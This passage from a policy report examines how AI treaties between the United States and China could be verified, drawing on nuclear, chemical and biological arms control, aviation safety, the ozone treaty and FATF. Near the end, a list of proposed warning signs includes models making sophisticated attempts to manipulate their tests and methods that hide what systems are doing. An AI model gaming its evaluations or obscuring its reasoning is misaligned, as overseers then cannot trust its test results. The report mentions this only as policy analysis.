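In the model, even a surprisingly low chance of detection can also deter cheating. At the minimum level of monitoring, inspectors have only a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time, but that is enough to make cheating not worthwhile with these numbers. A 90 per cent chance would require six times as much monitoring, which neither country would pay for in this example. However, Gan assumes that being overtaken even briefly is decisive, although in the simulation a leader that waited out the whole pause would fall behind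 for a time but still be first to develop AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

Whatever the exact dates, if chips accumulate during a pause, inspections that were good enough at the start will eventually be too slow. Plan A is particularly vulnerable to this because it lets both countries keep building data centres and includes a five-year pause. In Gan's model, an agreement that also froze the number of chips would prevent this.

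### What could be checked, and when

Governments could check some promises now if they had access to the sites. Inspectors could confirm that declared chips are where they should be and that factories send new ones only to registered owners. Satellite images could show whether a country had failed to declare an ordinary data centre above 10 megawatts. Any institute can repeat a published safety test on an open-weight model. These checks would not reveal what a closed data centre had been computing, but they would make a secret project on the scale of 10^26 FLOP difficult and risky.

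Other promises cannot be verified until better tools exist. These include promises to release only the version of a model that passed its tests, to let outsiders test a model without exposing its parameters, and not to carry out large training runs in known data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from a research group at the University of Oxford, estimates that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would have to install special-purpose devices in the data centres and build a shared facility that both sides trust. The experiments of 2026 make this look plausible for large runs, but much less so for a limit of 10^24 FLOP, which leaves little room for error.

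Governments may never be able to check some promises reliably. Small experiments use too little computing power to be detected, and a handful of people can use a stolen or secretly kept copy of a model without much hardware. Inspectors could confirm that a model scored below an agreed limit on a test of dangerous abilities, but not that it would behave well in every situation. The Oxford researchers also see severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. That is a problem for the understanding Bessent described in November, that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, because a software update could quickly remove the human from a weapon's controls. A ban on particular research methods would be just as hard to police and would depend almost entirely on informers and spies.

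## What treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons show

Good verification tools are useless if governments refuse to let anyone use them, and rival governments usually have refused. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. The count includes terms that victors imposed on defeated states, such as those in the Treaty of Versailles. Five attempts to control nuclear, chemical and biological weapons help explain when rivals accept limits.

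### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, the American representative, proposed to a new United Nations commission that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb fuel. The officials and scientists behind the plan doubted that inspectors alone could control national plants that could quickly switch to making weapons. Under the plan, no country could veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls worked.

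Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order, in which governments would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones before setting up controls. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, neither side changed its position in the next six months. The commission adopted Baruch's principles on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a news article from that day reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. But the plan also had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

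Soviet leaders did not object to all inspection. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, describes a scientific adviser warning that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all control. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, but he wanted them within the Security Council system. In August 1945 he had also started a crash programme to build a bomb, and the Soviet Union tested one four years later. Looking back after forty years, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up the bomb and had known that President Truman would not give up his.

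If Gromyko was right, better drafting would not have saved the Baruch Plan. Under Baruch's timetable, Soviet scientists would have had to stop work while the United States still had bombs, so if the plan had later collapsed, Moscow would have had none. A freeze on frontier AI would put China in a milder version of that position. Baruch also wanted to abolish the veto, and Moscow refused. The MIRI draft avoids that dispute by giving Washington and Beijing a veto each.

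### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Iraq's hidden programme

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 was less ambitious. It left nuclear industries under national control and divided its members into two classes. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire any. In return, they could use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, with help from countries that already had it.

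The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks the promise by keeping accounts of nuclear material. A government declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers, install cameras, and return to see whether the amounts still match the records. They try to detect the loss of as little as 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly what a country would need for its first bomb.

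Such accounts can miss undeclared work, as they did in Iraq. Iraq joined the treaty in 1969, and inspectors regularly visited its declared material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, without finding anything missing. Meanwhile, in other buildings at the same complex, Iraqi scientists were developing ways to enrich uranium, and they were building larger plants elsewhere. The agency discovered the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War of 1991. Its inspectors had been checking whether Iraq's declarations were correct but had done little to check whether they were complete.

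The agency's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that each state can choose to accept. A government that accepts it declares much more, including uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit other places at 24 hours' notice and wipe surfaces to check for microscopic traces of uranium. About 140 states have brought the protocol into force.

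In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty helped limit their spread, and so did American and Soviet protection of allies, which gave many countries less reason to build a bomb. The treaty did least to restrain the governments most determined to have nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

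### From SALT to the end of New START

Washington and Moscow began to limit their own arsenals in 1972, with the agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I).

| Agreement | What it limited | Main checks | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | Launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites | Meant to last five years; a successor never took effect |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspections and permanent monitoring of a factory on each side | The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
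| START I (1991) | Long-range warheads, missiles and bombers | Up to 28 short-notice inspections a year | Expired in 2009 |
| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each | Up to 18 inspections a year by each side | Russia suspended it in 2023; expired in February 2026 |

A similar proposal to freeze missile numbers had failed in 1964. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes the later success to satellites, which had become good enough to count missile silos without the other country's permission. But satellites could not show how many warheads each missile carried. SALT I therefore limited launchers, and both countries fitted more warheads to each missile. Developers would respond similarly to a limit on training compute, by putting more effort into better algorithms.

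The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty covered missiles on mobile launchers, which satellites could lose track of. American negotiators at first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", but dropped the demand after realising that it would also let Soviet inspectors walk around American weapons factories. The two sides agreed on narrower access. At one Soviet factory, for example, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes another device, which used neutron measurements to distinguish a banned missile from a permitted one that looked the same. Under the treaty, the two countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles.

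New START had fewer inspections than START I, but each could gather more information (Union of Concerned Scientists, *Verification of New START*). In 2011 each side carried out all 18 inspections that the treaty allowed (US State Department, *New START Treaty Implementation Update*). By early 2019 the two countries had conducted 294 inspections and exchanged 17,516 notifications, about six a day (Federation of American Scientists, *Despite Obfuscations, New START Data Shows Continued Value Of Treaty*). Both had met the treaty's limits by the February 2018 deadline (Congressional Research Service, *The New START Treaty*, 2018).

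Verification under New START stopped before the treaty's limits on weapons did. The United States and Russia paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them after it invaded Ukraine. In February 2023 it suspended its part in the treaty's inspections and data exchanges. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that President Putin's conditions for resuming were an end to American support for Ukraine and talks that included Britain and France. According to the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, Russia finally decided to suspend because it had to report where it kept its bombers while Ukraine was attacking its airbases, apparently with American intelligence.

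Russia said it would keep to New START's numerical limits. American intelligence saw no large breach, but for three years in a row the State Department could not confirm that Russia was within the warhead limit (Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START*). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without a binding cap for the first time since 1972. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that both arsenals could nearly double if each country loaded as many warheads as its missiles and bombers can carry, but describes this as very unlikely.

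The American government wants a new treaty that also covers short-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia has more, according to Arms Control Today's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. President Trump wants China to join as well, but China has always refused because it has far fewer warheads. In November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no date and announced no negotiations on limits (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

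The Soviet Union refused to give up its bomb project in 1946 but accepted limits on its missiles in 1972, after it had caught up with the United States in numbers. China's position on warheads follows the same logic, and if China applied it to AI, it would reject any limit that kept the United States ahead.

### The Biological Weapons Convention and Soviet cheating

Under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, members promise not to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons, but they may keep them for medicine, defence and other peaceful work. President Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969, so the United States gave up very little by joining. The convention has no inspectorate. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

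The Soviet Union, one of the three governments responsible for keeping the treaty's official documents, expanded its secret programme after signing. Tens of thousands of people worked on it, many of them at Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was from Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who defected in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. Because the treaty had no inspections, neither government could have shown the other that it was complying.

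Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent six years negotiating a verification system of declarations and visits, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that visits would miss cheats but expose biodefence work and companies' secrets. Fujimoto and Benz attribute the convention's lack of verification to three features of biology, all of which AI shares: governments and private firms both have a stake in it, research skills have spread around the world, and most of the work has peaceful uses.

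### The Chemical Weapons Convention and private industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is the best evidence that inspectors can work in a large private industry. Its members promise to destroy their chemical weapons and never make more. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watched them destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of declared agents. The United States destroyed the last of its stocks in July 2023.

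The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Nerve agents such as sarin have almost no peaceful use, so members may make only small quantities for purposes such as research. Phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War, is also used to make plastics. The convention doesn't cap how much of it a plant can make, but the plant must report production above 30 tonnes a year and can be inspected if it makes more than 200. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, inspectors visited about 240 industrial sites a year. Chemical companies helped to design the system and took part in trial inspections before the treaty was finished. They also had a commercial reason to support the treaty, because members restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries that haven't joined.

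A member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council vote to stop it within 12 hours. The MIRI draft would instead require every Council member to approve a challenge inspection. Even with the easier rule, no government asked for a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. If inspectors find nothing, the government that made the accusation looks foolish, and it may face a request to inspect its own sites in return.

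Syria's case showed that inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention could establish that chemical weapons had been used, but could not stop their use or punish those responsible. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But it had not declared everything, and its forces went on using sarin and chlorine. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN investigation that had blamed the Syrian government. The OPCW's members then voted, by 82 to 24, to let the organisation itself identify those responsible.

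### Why rivals refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman argue that governments refuse unrestricted inspections because inspectors learn more than whether a government is complying. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles also shows how to attack the base. The usual explanation for the shortage of arms control agreements is that each side expects the other to cheat, but Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a government could remove the suspicion by letting inspectors go wherever they liked.

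In one mathematical model of arms control, one state may arm in secret, and its rival can respond by arming or attacking. Inspectors need enough access that secret arming is not worth the risk of being caught. But if that access reveals too much, the rival does better by using the information than by keeping the agreement. An agreement is possible only if some level of access avoids both problems.

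Suppose that, in negotiating an AI treaty, the United States insists on at least a 50 per cent chance of catching a banned training run, while China will accept no more than a 5 per cent chance of losing its best model to spies.

| Access | Chance of catching a violation | Chance of losing the model |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips | 20% | Almost 0% |
| Inspectors use sealed devices to check samples of the work | 60% | 2% |
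| Inspectors use the computers and read the code | 95% | 20% |

Only the sealed devices satisfy both governments. If the devices do not exist yet, or if one side thinks the other has tampered with them, the governments do not reach an agreement, even though both might prefer one to a race. The INF negotiators succeeded because they found an intermediate option of this kind.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, rivals could always find an acceptable deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying. Coe and Vaynman assume that inspections cost little compared with an arms race. Gan's model treats monitoring as expensive but leaves out the danger of exposing secrets. Governments negotiating over AI would face both the expense and the danger, so agreement could be harder to reach than either model implies.

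Iraq after 1991 is Coe and Vaynman's starkest example. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons and also protected Saddam. The CIA had placed people in the inspection teams while supporting attempts to overthrow him. American leaders took his obstruction as evidence that he still had weapons, and it contributed to the invasion of 2003. A refusal to admit inspectors to a Chinese data centre would therefore be weak evidence of a banned project, especially if the building also served the army or the security services.

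The naval treaties between the world wars show the opposite. Britain, the United States, Japan and other powers limited battleships without inspectors, because a ship that took years to build in an open yard was hard to hide. They could not agree to limit aircraft, because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Britain also feared that inspections would reveal how low its military stocks had fallen. Coe and Vaynman note that a ban on all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, would have made limits on armies easier to check but done great harm to the economy. The MIRI draft's low training limit would similarly sacrifice useful civilian technology.

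Unwillingness to make a deal can be an obstacle, as well as secrecy. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that the two sides must be seriously open to a deal before its checks matter, and Gromyko's account of 1946 supports this. Good relations do not seem to be necessary, since an analysis in War on the Rocks finds that arms control has been possible in tense periods as well as calmer ones. Vaynman argues that political upheaval can help. A government that is sure its rival will cheat will not negotiate, but if events make it less sure, it may take a chance on a heavily monitored agreement. She thinks such uncertainty in both Washington and Moscow probably made the INF Treaty possible.

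### Applying this to data centres and model weights

The machines in a data centre may hold secrets that have nothing to do with compliance, such as a model's weights, the methods used to train it, customers' private data and work for the armed forces. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be least threatening at civilian sites in countries with a free press, because less about those sites is still secret. That suggests American data centres would be easier to open to inspectors than Chinese ones, although some American cloud companies also handle classified work.

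A model's weights are more exposed to spies than a missile's design, because a spy who copies the weights has the finished product and doesn't need to build anything. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail.

This danger is easier to control than it looks, because checking a model requires little data to leave the building. A sealed device that could send out only 1,000 bits a second would need more than 250 years to transmit that model, but only 80 seconds to transmit a ten-kilobyte description of a better training method. Such monitoring devices could therefore protect weights quite well, but would do much less to protect ideas.

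The locations of data centres are also sensitive. A register of every data centre, with its power supply and cooling, would double as a target list for the kind of sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose. It would add little about the largest sites, which satellites can already see, but would reveal far more about small or well-hidden ones. A government that feared attack would be most reluctant to declare those.

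Coe and Vaynman suggest three things that could ease the conflict between openness and security: a neutral inspectorate, better sensors that work from a distance, and more open societies. The CIA's use of the Iraq inspections is a reason to doubt that an inspectorate will stay neutral. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites. It accused the agency of having helped the attackers, which the agency denied. Better sensors look more promising for AI than the other two, because both governments could examine them in advance.

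### How far the nuclear analogy goes

In a June 2026 paper focused on military AI, Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American government laboratory, argue for learning from nuclear arms control. They say it dealt with dangers of comparable size and provides the longest record of hostile superpowers building checks they could rely on. Its basic ideas are also familiar to many AI researchers.

AI differs from nuclear weapons in several ways. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while companies lead in AI. Nuclear weapons need large physical plants, whereas software is easy to copy and move. Nuclear weapons also developed over decades, which gave negotiators time to keep up. The most important difference is that nuclear inspectors measure physical things, and experts from any country can repeat the measurements, but no accepted method can show that an AI model will not make a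 catastrophic decision in a crisis. If rival governments used such models for military advice, neither could confirm that the other's model would comply with a treaty.

Fujimoto and Benz conclude that it may be too early for formal limits on military AI. They recommend research on verification and confidence-building measures, such as openness about military AI projects. They also suggest limiting compute only in military systems, to avoid restricting civilian innovation. That would reduce the economic cost but put inspectors in the most secret facilities. Coe and Vaynman point out that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but not of military bases. Their theory suggests that negotiators should begin with commercial data centres.

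The five cases differ in several features that affect how easily states can agree on limits.

| Subject | What inspectors can count | Civilian value | Main owners | Speed of change | Agreement on the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | Kilograms of uranium and plutonium | Electricity and medicine | States and regulated companies | Slow | Strong |
| Long-range missiles | Missiles, launchers and, with access, warheads | Very little | States | Slow | Strong |
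| Chemical weapons | Tonnes of listed chemicals | Very high | Private companies | Fairly slow | Strong, after use in war |
| Biological weapons | Very little, since germs multiply | Very high | Companies, universities and states | Fast | Strong in public, but Soviet leaders kept building |
| Frontier AI | Chips, but not copies of a model or ideas | Very high | Private companies | Months | Weak |

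AI resembles nuclear weapons in that it depends on physical materials inspectors can count, in this case chips. Once a model exists, it is more like a biological weapon, because it can be copied many times and the skills to use it are widespread. These comparisons favour controls on training over controls on use, though the nuclear comparison weakens as better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed.

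The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that an industry can be inspected even when it is privately owned and has great civilian value. But governments wanted to get rid of chemical weapons and keep the chemical industry, and could usually tell the two apart. This separation is harder with frontier AI, because the model that worries governments is often the same one that companies want to sell.

Disagreement about the danger is probably a bigger obstacle to an agreement on AI than the technology. Everyone who negotiated over nuclear weapons knew what had happened to Hiroshima. Soldiers had used poison gas on a large scale in the First World War, almost 80 years before governments agreed to ban its possession. Nothing comparable has happened with AI. But shared fear was not enough to produce a nuclear agreement in 1946, and SALT I came from a narrower calculation that a costly race was giving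 neither side an advantage. Washington and Beijing could likewise agree on AI limits without agreeing on how likely extinction is, provided each thought the limits would leave it better off.

### What could carry over to AI

Declarations would be the easiest element to borrow. Iraq's example is a reason to make them broad, as the Additional Protocol does. If governments report chip imports, cooling equipment and large research projects as well as data centres, false entries are harder to keep consistent. The six notifications a day under New START show that rivals can regularly exchange sensitive information, at least until one of them feels that the information puts its forces in danger.

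AI inspections could follow the model of the chemical weapons treaty, with routine visits to commercial sites and challenge inspections that go ahead unless a large majority objects. Routine visits are valuable despite their modest findings because nobody has to make an accusation to start one. Negotiators could also keep AI inspections separate from other disputes, but experience with New START suggests that this separation would be unlikely to survive a war. Arms sales to Taiwan also led China to suspend nuclear talks with the United States in 2024.

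The chemical convention also matches the burden of checks to the danger. Under a similar system for AI, a hospital's computers would face no checks, the operator of a medium-sized cluster would file reports and a frontier training site would receive inspectors. The convention also provides for "managed access", which lets the host protect its secrets during a challenge inspection by covering equipment or logging off computers. Inspectors at a data centre would need a different arrangement, because they would be there to check the computers themselves. The sealed devices under development are meant to provide one.

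The NPT offers countries benefits in return for restraint, and a similar offer could help bring countries without frontier developers into an AI agreement. But such benefits can be misused. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. An AI agreement could reduce this risk by giving members access to models that run in monitored data centres instead of handing over the weights. A supplier can withdraw such access if a member breaks the rules, so some governments would not want to depend on it.

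Nuclear accounting would not work for the models themselves, because copying a model leaves the original unchanged, while removing 8 kilograms of plutonium from a store leaves a measurable shortfall. Soviet and American inspectors could watch workers cut up missiles, but nobody can prove that a company has deleted its last copy of a model's weights. Inspectors would also have no equivalent of the wipe test, because a finished calculation leaves no particles to collect.

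Lists that change only by diplomatic agreement would also be too slow. In March 2018, attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed in November 2019 to add such agents to its list of controlled substances, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

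## What aviation, ozone and financial rules show

Frontier AI is mostly a commercial product that governments want more of, so the rules for useful but dangerous civilian industries may be a closer precedent than weapons treaties, which are meant to destroy weapons or stop them from spreading. Airlines, refrigerant makers and banks all operate under international rules designed to reduce harm while letting business continue.

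### Aviation: common standards, national penalties

In September 1944 the United States invited other governments to a conference in Chicago to agree how civil aircraft would cross borders after the war. By December, 52 countries had signed the Chicago Convention. American factories built most of the world's transport planes, so the United States gained a lot from common rules on airworthiness, crew licences and radio procedures, which let its aircraft land almost anywhere. The governments left the more contentious question of who could fly which routes to separate deals.

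The convention created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency. Its council adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote, and the standard takes effect unless a majority of member states object. A government that will not follow a standard must report how its own rules differ. Governments can accept majority voting more easily because they can openly opt out.

ICAO also audits governments to see whether they have the laws, inspectors and procedures to supervise their airlines. The average country meets roughly 70 per cent of the requirements. ICAO cannot ground an airline. The penalties come instead from regulators in the markets that airlines most want to reach. After a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York in 1990, killing 73 people, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began assessing whether foreign governments met ICAO's standards.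 If a government fails, its airlines may keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones. The FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021 and restored its rating 28 months later, after Mexico reformed its aviation law.

The European Union bans unsafe airlines, and in 2007 it banned all of Indonesia's. Indonesia's score in ICAO's audits rose from about 45 per cent in 2014 to about 80 per cent in 2017, and the EU lifted the last of the bans in 2018.

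When an airliner crashes, the country where it happened leads the investigation, and the countries that designed, built, registered and operated the aircraft can take part. Investigators look for ways to prevent another crash and leave the courts to decide who is to blame. Under a similar rule for AI, Australia would have led the investigation of the Medicare breach, with American officials taking part. Governments don't always follow the aviation rules, however. According to IATA, the airlines' association, they had published final reports on only 57 per cent of the accidents between 2018 and 2023.

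An airline passenger's risk of dying fell from about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Better engines, radar and flight simulators account for much of this drop, and nobody can say exactly how much is due to ICAO.

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, showed the risk of relying on another country's regulator. Other countries had largely relied on the US regulator, the FAA, to approve the aircraft, and the FAA had left much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. China grounded the plane the day after the second crash, and the FAA followed two days later. European regulators then insisted on reviewing the design themselves. If national institutes tested their own countries' AI models, as some supporters of an international body propose, other governments would rely on those institutes in the same way.

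### Ozone: cuts that could tighten

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once the standard chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists in California warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The United States stopped using them in most sprays in 1978, ahead of nearly all other countries, and later pressed European governments to accept international cuts. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

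The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had cut CFCs alone, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion. This corresponds to the two-state example with a loss of 1,000 points, in which each government does better by being careful whatever the other does. The United States could justify its own cuts without trusting any other country, but the protocol was still worth having because it more than doubled the American benefit. The Senate approved the treaty with no votes against.

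The American company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had long opposed regulation but came out in favour of international limits in 1986. It expected the United States to regulate CFCs anyway, and a worldwide rule would stop foreign competitors from taking its customers and create a market for the substitutes it was developing. The AI companies that now ask for common standards are in a similar position.

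The protocol's most useful feature for AI may be that the parties can speed up the cuts by a two-thirds vote, without ratifying anything new. Expert panels inform these decisions by reviewing the science and the available substitutes at least every four years. Adding a chemical to the list still takes an amendment that each country has to ratify. In 1990 the parties replaced the planned halving with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996.

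Countries that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol lost trade. Members stopped buying CFCs from non-members in 1990 and later stopped selling to them. They also restricted imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. South Korea, which exported many of these products, joined in 1992. Taiwan could not join because most governments do not recognise it as a state, but it followed the limits anyway to protect its exports. An AI treaty would need a similar way for Taiwan to follow its rules without joining, since Taiwan makes nearly all the leading AI chips.

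Poorer countries got ten extra years and a fund, set up in 1990, to pay for the switch to substitutes. The fund has spent more than $4 billion. China and India refused to sign in 1987 but joined in 1991 and 1992, once the money was available.

Every UN member has now ratified the protocol, and the parties have eliminated about 99 per cent of the chemicals it controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover by around 2066. Some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 the parties agreed to cut those too.

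There has also been cheating. In 2018 American scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities tightened enforcement and emissions fell. Scientists could detect the breach without entering a Chinese factory because the gas had spread through the atmosphere, but a secret AI training run leaves no such trace.

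### Money laundering: lists without a treaty

The G7 group of rich democracies set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to stop drug traffickers from hiding their profits in banks. The FATF is not based on a treaty. The United States had made money laundering a crime three years earlier, and common rules were likely to put foreign banks under similar duties and help American police follow money abroad. After the attacks of September 2001, members extended the rules to cover terrorist financing.

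FATF publishes 40 recommendations, such as requiring banks to know who their customers are. Experts from other countries assess each country's laws and how well they work in practice. A country with serious failings can go on the "grey list". Its government promises to carry out an action plan, reports on progress and receives a visit from assessors. The members then decide by consensus whether to remove the country from the list, according to a guide from Uganda's financial intelligence authority, FIA (2025). FATF also asks for stricter checks or countermeasures against countries on its black list, currently Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

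Banks and investors become wary of countries on FATF's *grey list* (2026), even though FATF does not ask banks to apply extra checks to those countries or cut off customers from them. The US Treasury tells American banks to consider both the grey list and FATF's black list when they review their procedures, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP.

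This pressure can produce new laws quickly. FATF's first list, published in June 2000, named 15 places, including Israel and Russia. Israel passed a money-laundering law two months later. Russia passed one in 2001 and joined FATF in 2003. By October 2024, FATF had publicly identified 112 countries and territories and removed 85 of them after reforms, according to *"Black and grey" lists* by SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence agency. Monaco, which is rich and depends on its banks, left the grey list in October 2026 after 28 months, having increased its penalties and seized more suspected criminal property. *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026) reports that Vietnam stayed on the grey list and received a warning about slow reform.

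Changing what happens in practice is much harder than changing laws. FATF's *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (2022) found that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36 per cent in 2012. But only 10 per cent supervised banks and other businesses effectively, and 97 per cent had low or moderate ratings for preventing laundering in the private sector. About half had adequate rules for revealing who really owns a company, while only 9 per cent applied them effectively. FATF complained that many governments took a "tick box" approach.

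Lack of money and skill explains part of this gap. *Soft Law, Hard Consequences* (Bello, 2026) argues that politics matters too. Grey-listing hurts ordinary businesses and citizens, but the politically connected people who benefit from hidden ownership lose little, so they may be content with a law that nobody enforces.

FATF has also been lenient with powerful countries. In 2016 its assessors rated the United States non-compliant with its standard on identifying company owners, but FATF did not put the country on either of its lists. Congress later required most companies to report their owners, and in March 2025 the Treasury dropped the requirement for American companies. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, but had not put Russia on either list by June 2026.

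Poor countries made up much of the grey list. FATF (2024) changed its criteria to focus on its own members, on high-income countries and on countries with financial assets of more than $10 billion, and expected this to halve the number of low-capacity countries it listed. An AI regime could avoid the problem from the start by reviewing only countries with large amounts of compute.

### Wagman's pact without trust

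Several people have proposed copying FATF for AI. Shankar suggested it in 2024 in *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists earlier proposals. Shlomit Wagman, now a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, chaired FATF's risk group and the Israeli authority that enforces the law Israel passed after FATF listed the country.

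In September 2026 Wagman proposed that the United States and China should negotiate when to brake instead of how fast to go. They would agree in advance on early warning signs, such as:

- AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research
- more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or hacking abilities
- unusual increases in the use of compute
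- methods that make it much harder for people to see what a system is doing

If these signs showed that a dangerous ability was approaching too fast for safeguards to keep up, developers would slow or pause specified steps before reaching it. The Call for Control also has thresholds, but crossing one would only lead governments to meet, whereas Wagman's pact would set the response in advance. The United States and China would need to agree only about a few catastrophes that neither wants, not about privacy, censorship or military use.

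She had described how such a system would work in May, in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (2026). Panels of experts from governments and the private sector would judge whether companies and states met agreed criteria. Those that did would gain market access and cooperation, while the rest would face rising costs. She thinks a US–China understanding would be essential, but that only a wider coalition such as the G20 could keep up the pressure.

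FATF's record supports the claim that states will change their laws without a treaty or mutual trust, but it gives less support to the idea that they will change their conduct. Wagman wants the panels to judge results instead of procedures. FATF has tried to do this since 2013, and its ratings show that assessors can identify a failure for years without ending it. Even the cryptocurrency rules, her example of a successful standard, fit this pattern. In 2019 FATF adopted a rule that crypto companies must send identifying details with each transfer. In July 2026, 83 per cent of the countries it surveyed had passed laws requiring this, but ANI's *FATF: Criminals Exploit Virtual Asset Regulation Gaps* (2026) reports that many had yet to put them into practice.

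Speed is a bigger problem. FATF is shortening its assessment cycle from ten years to six and will then give countries three years to correct their faults, according to Slaughter and May's *Financial Crime*. A pause on AI would have to take effect within weeks of a warning sign. Outsiders might notice an unusual increase in compute, but only someone inside the company would see that a model had tried to manipulate its tests. A developer might not look very hard for such signs if it expected that finding them would lead to a pause. Banks have a similar reason to overlook a good customer's suspicious payments, so governments fine banks that fail to report them. An AI pact would need an equivalent penalty, as well as evaluators working inside the companies.

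The pact would also depend most on the United States and China, the two countries that a FATF-style system is least able to discipline. Grey-listing works on Monaco because it needs foreign banks more than they need it. If an expert panel found that an American company had ignored a warning sign, it is hard to see which government would restrict the company's market access, or who would bear the consequences if China's government were at fault.

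### Where AI differs

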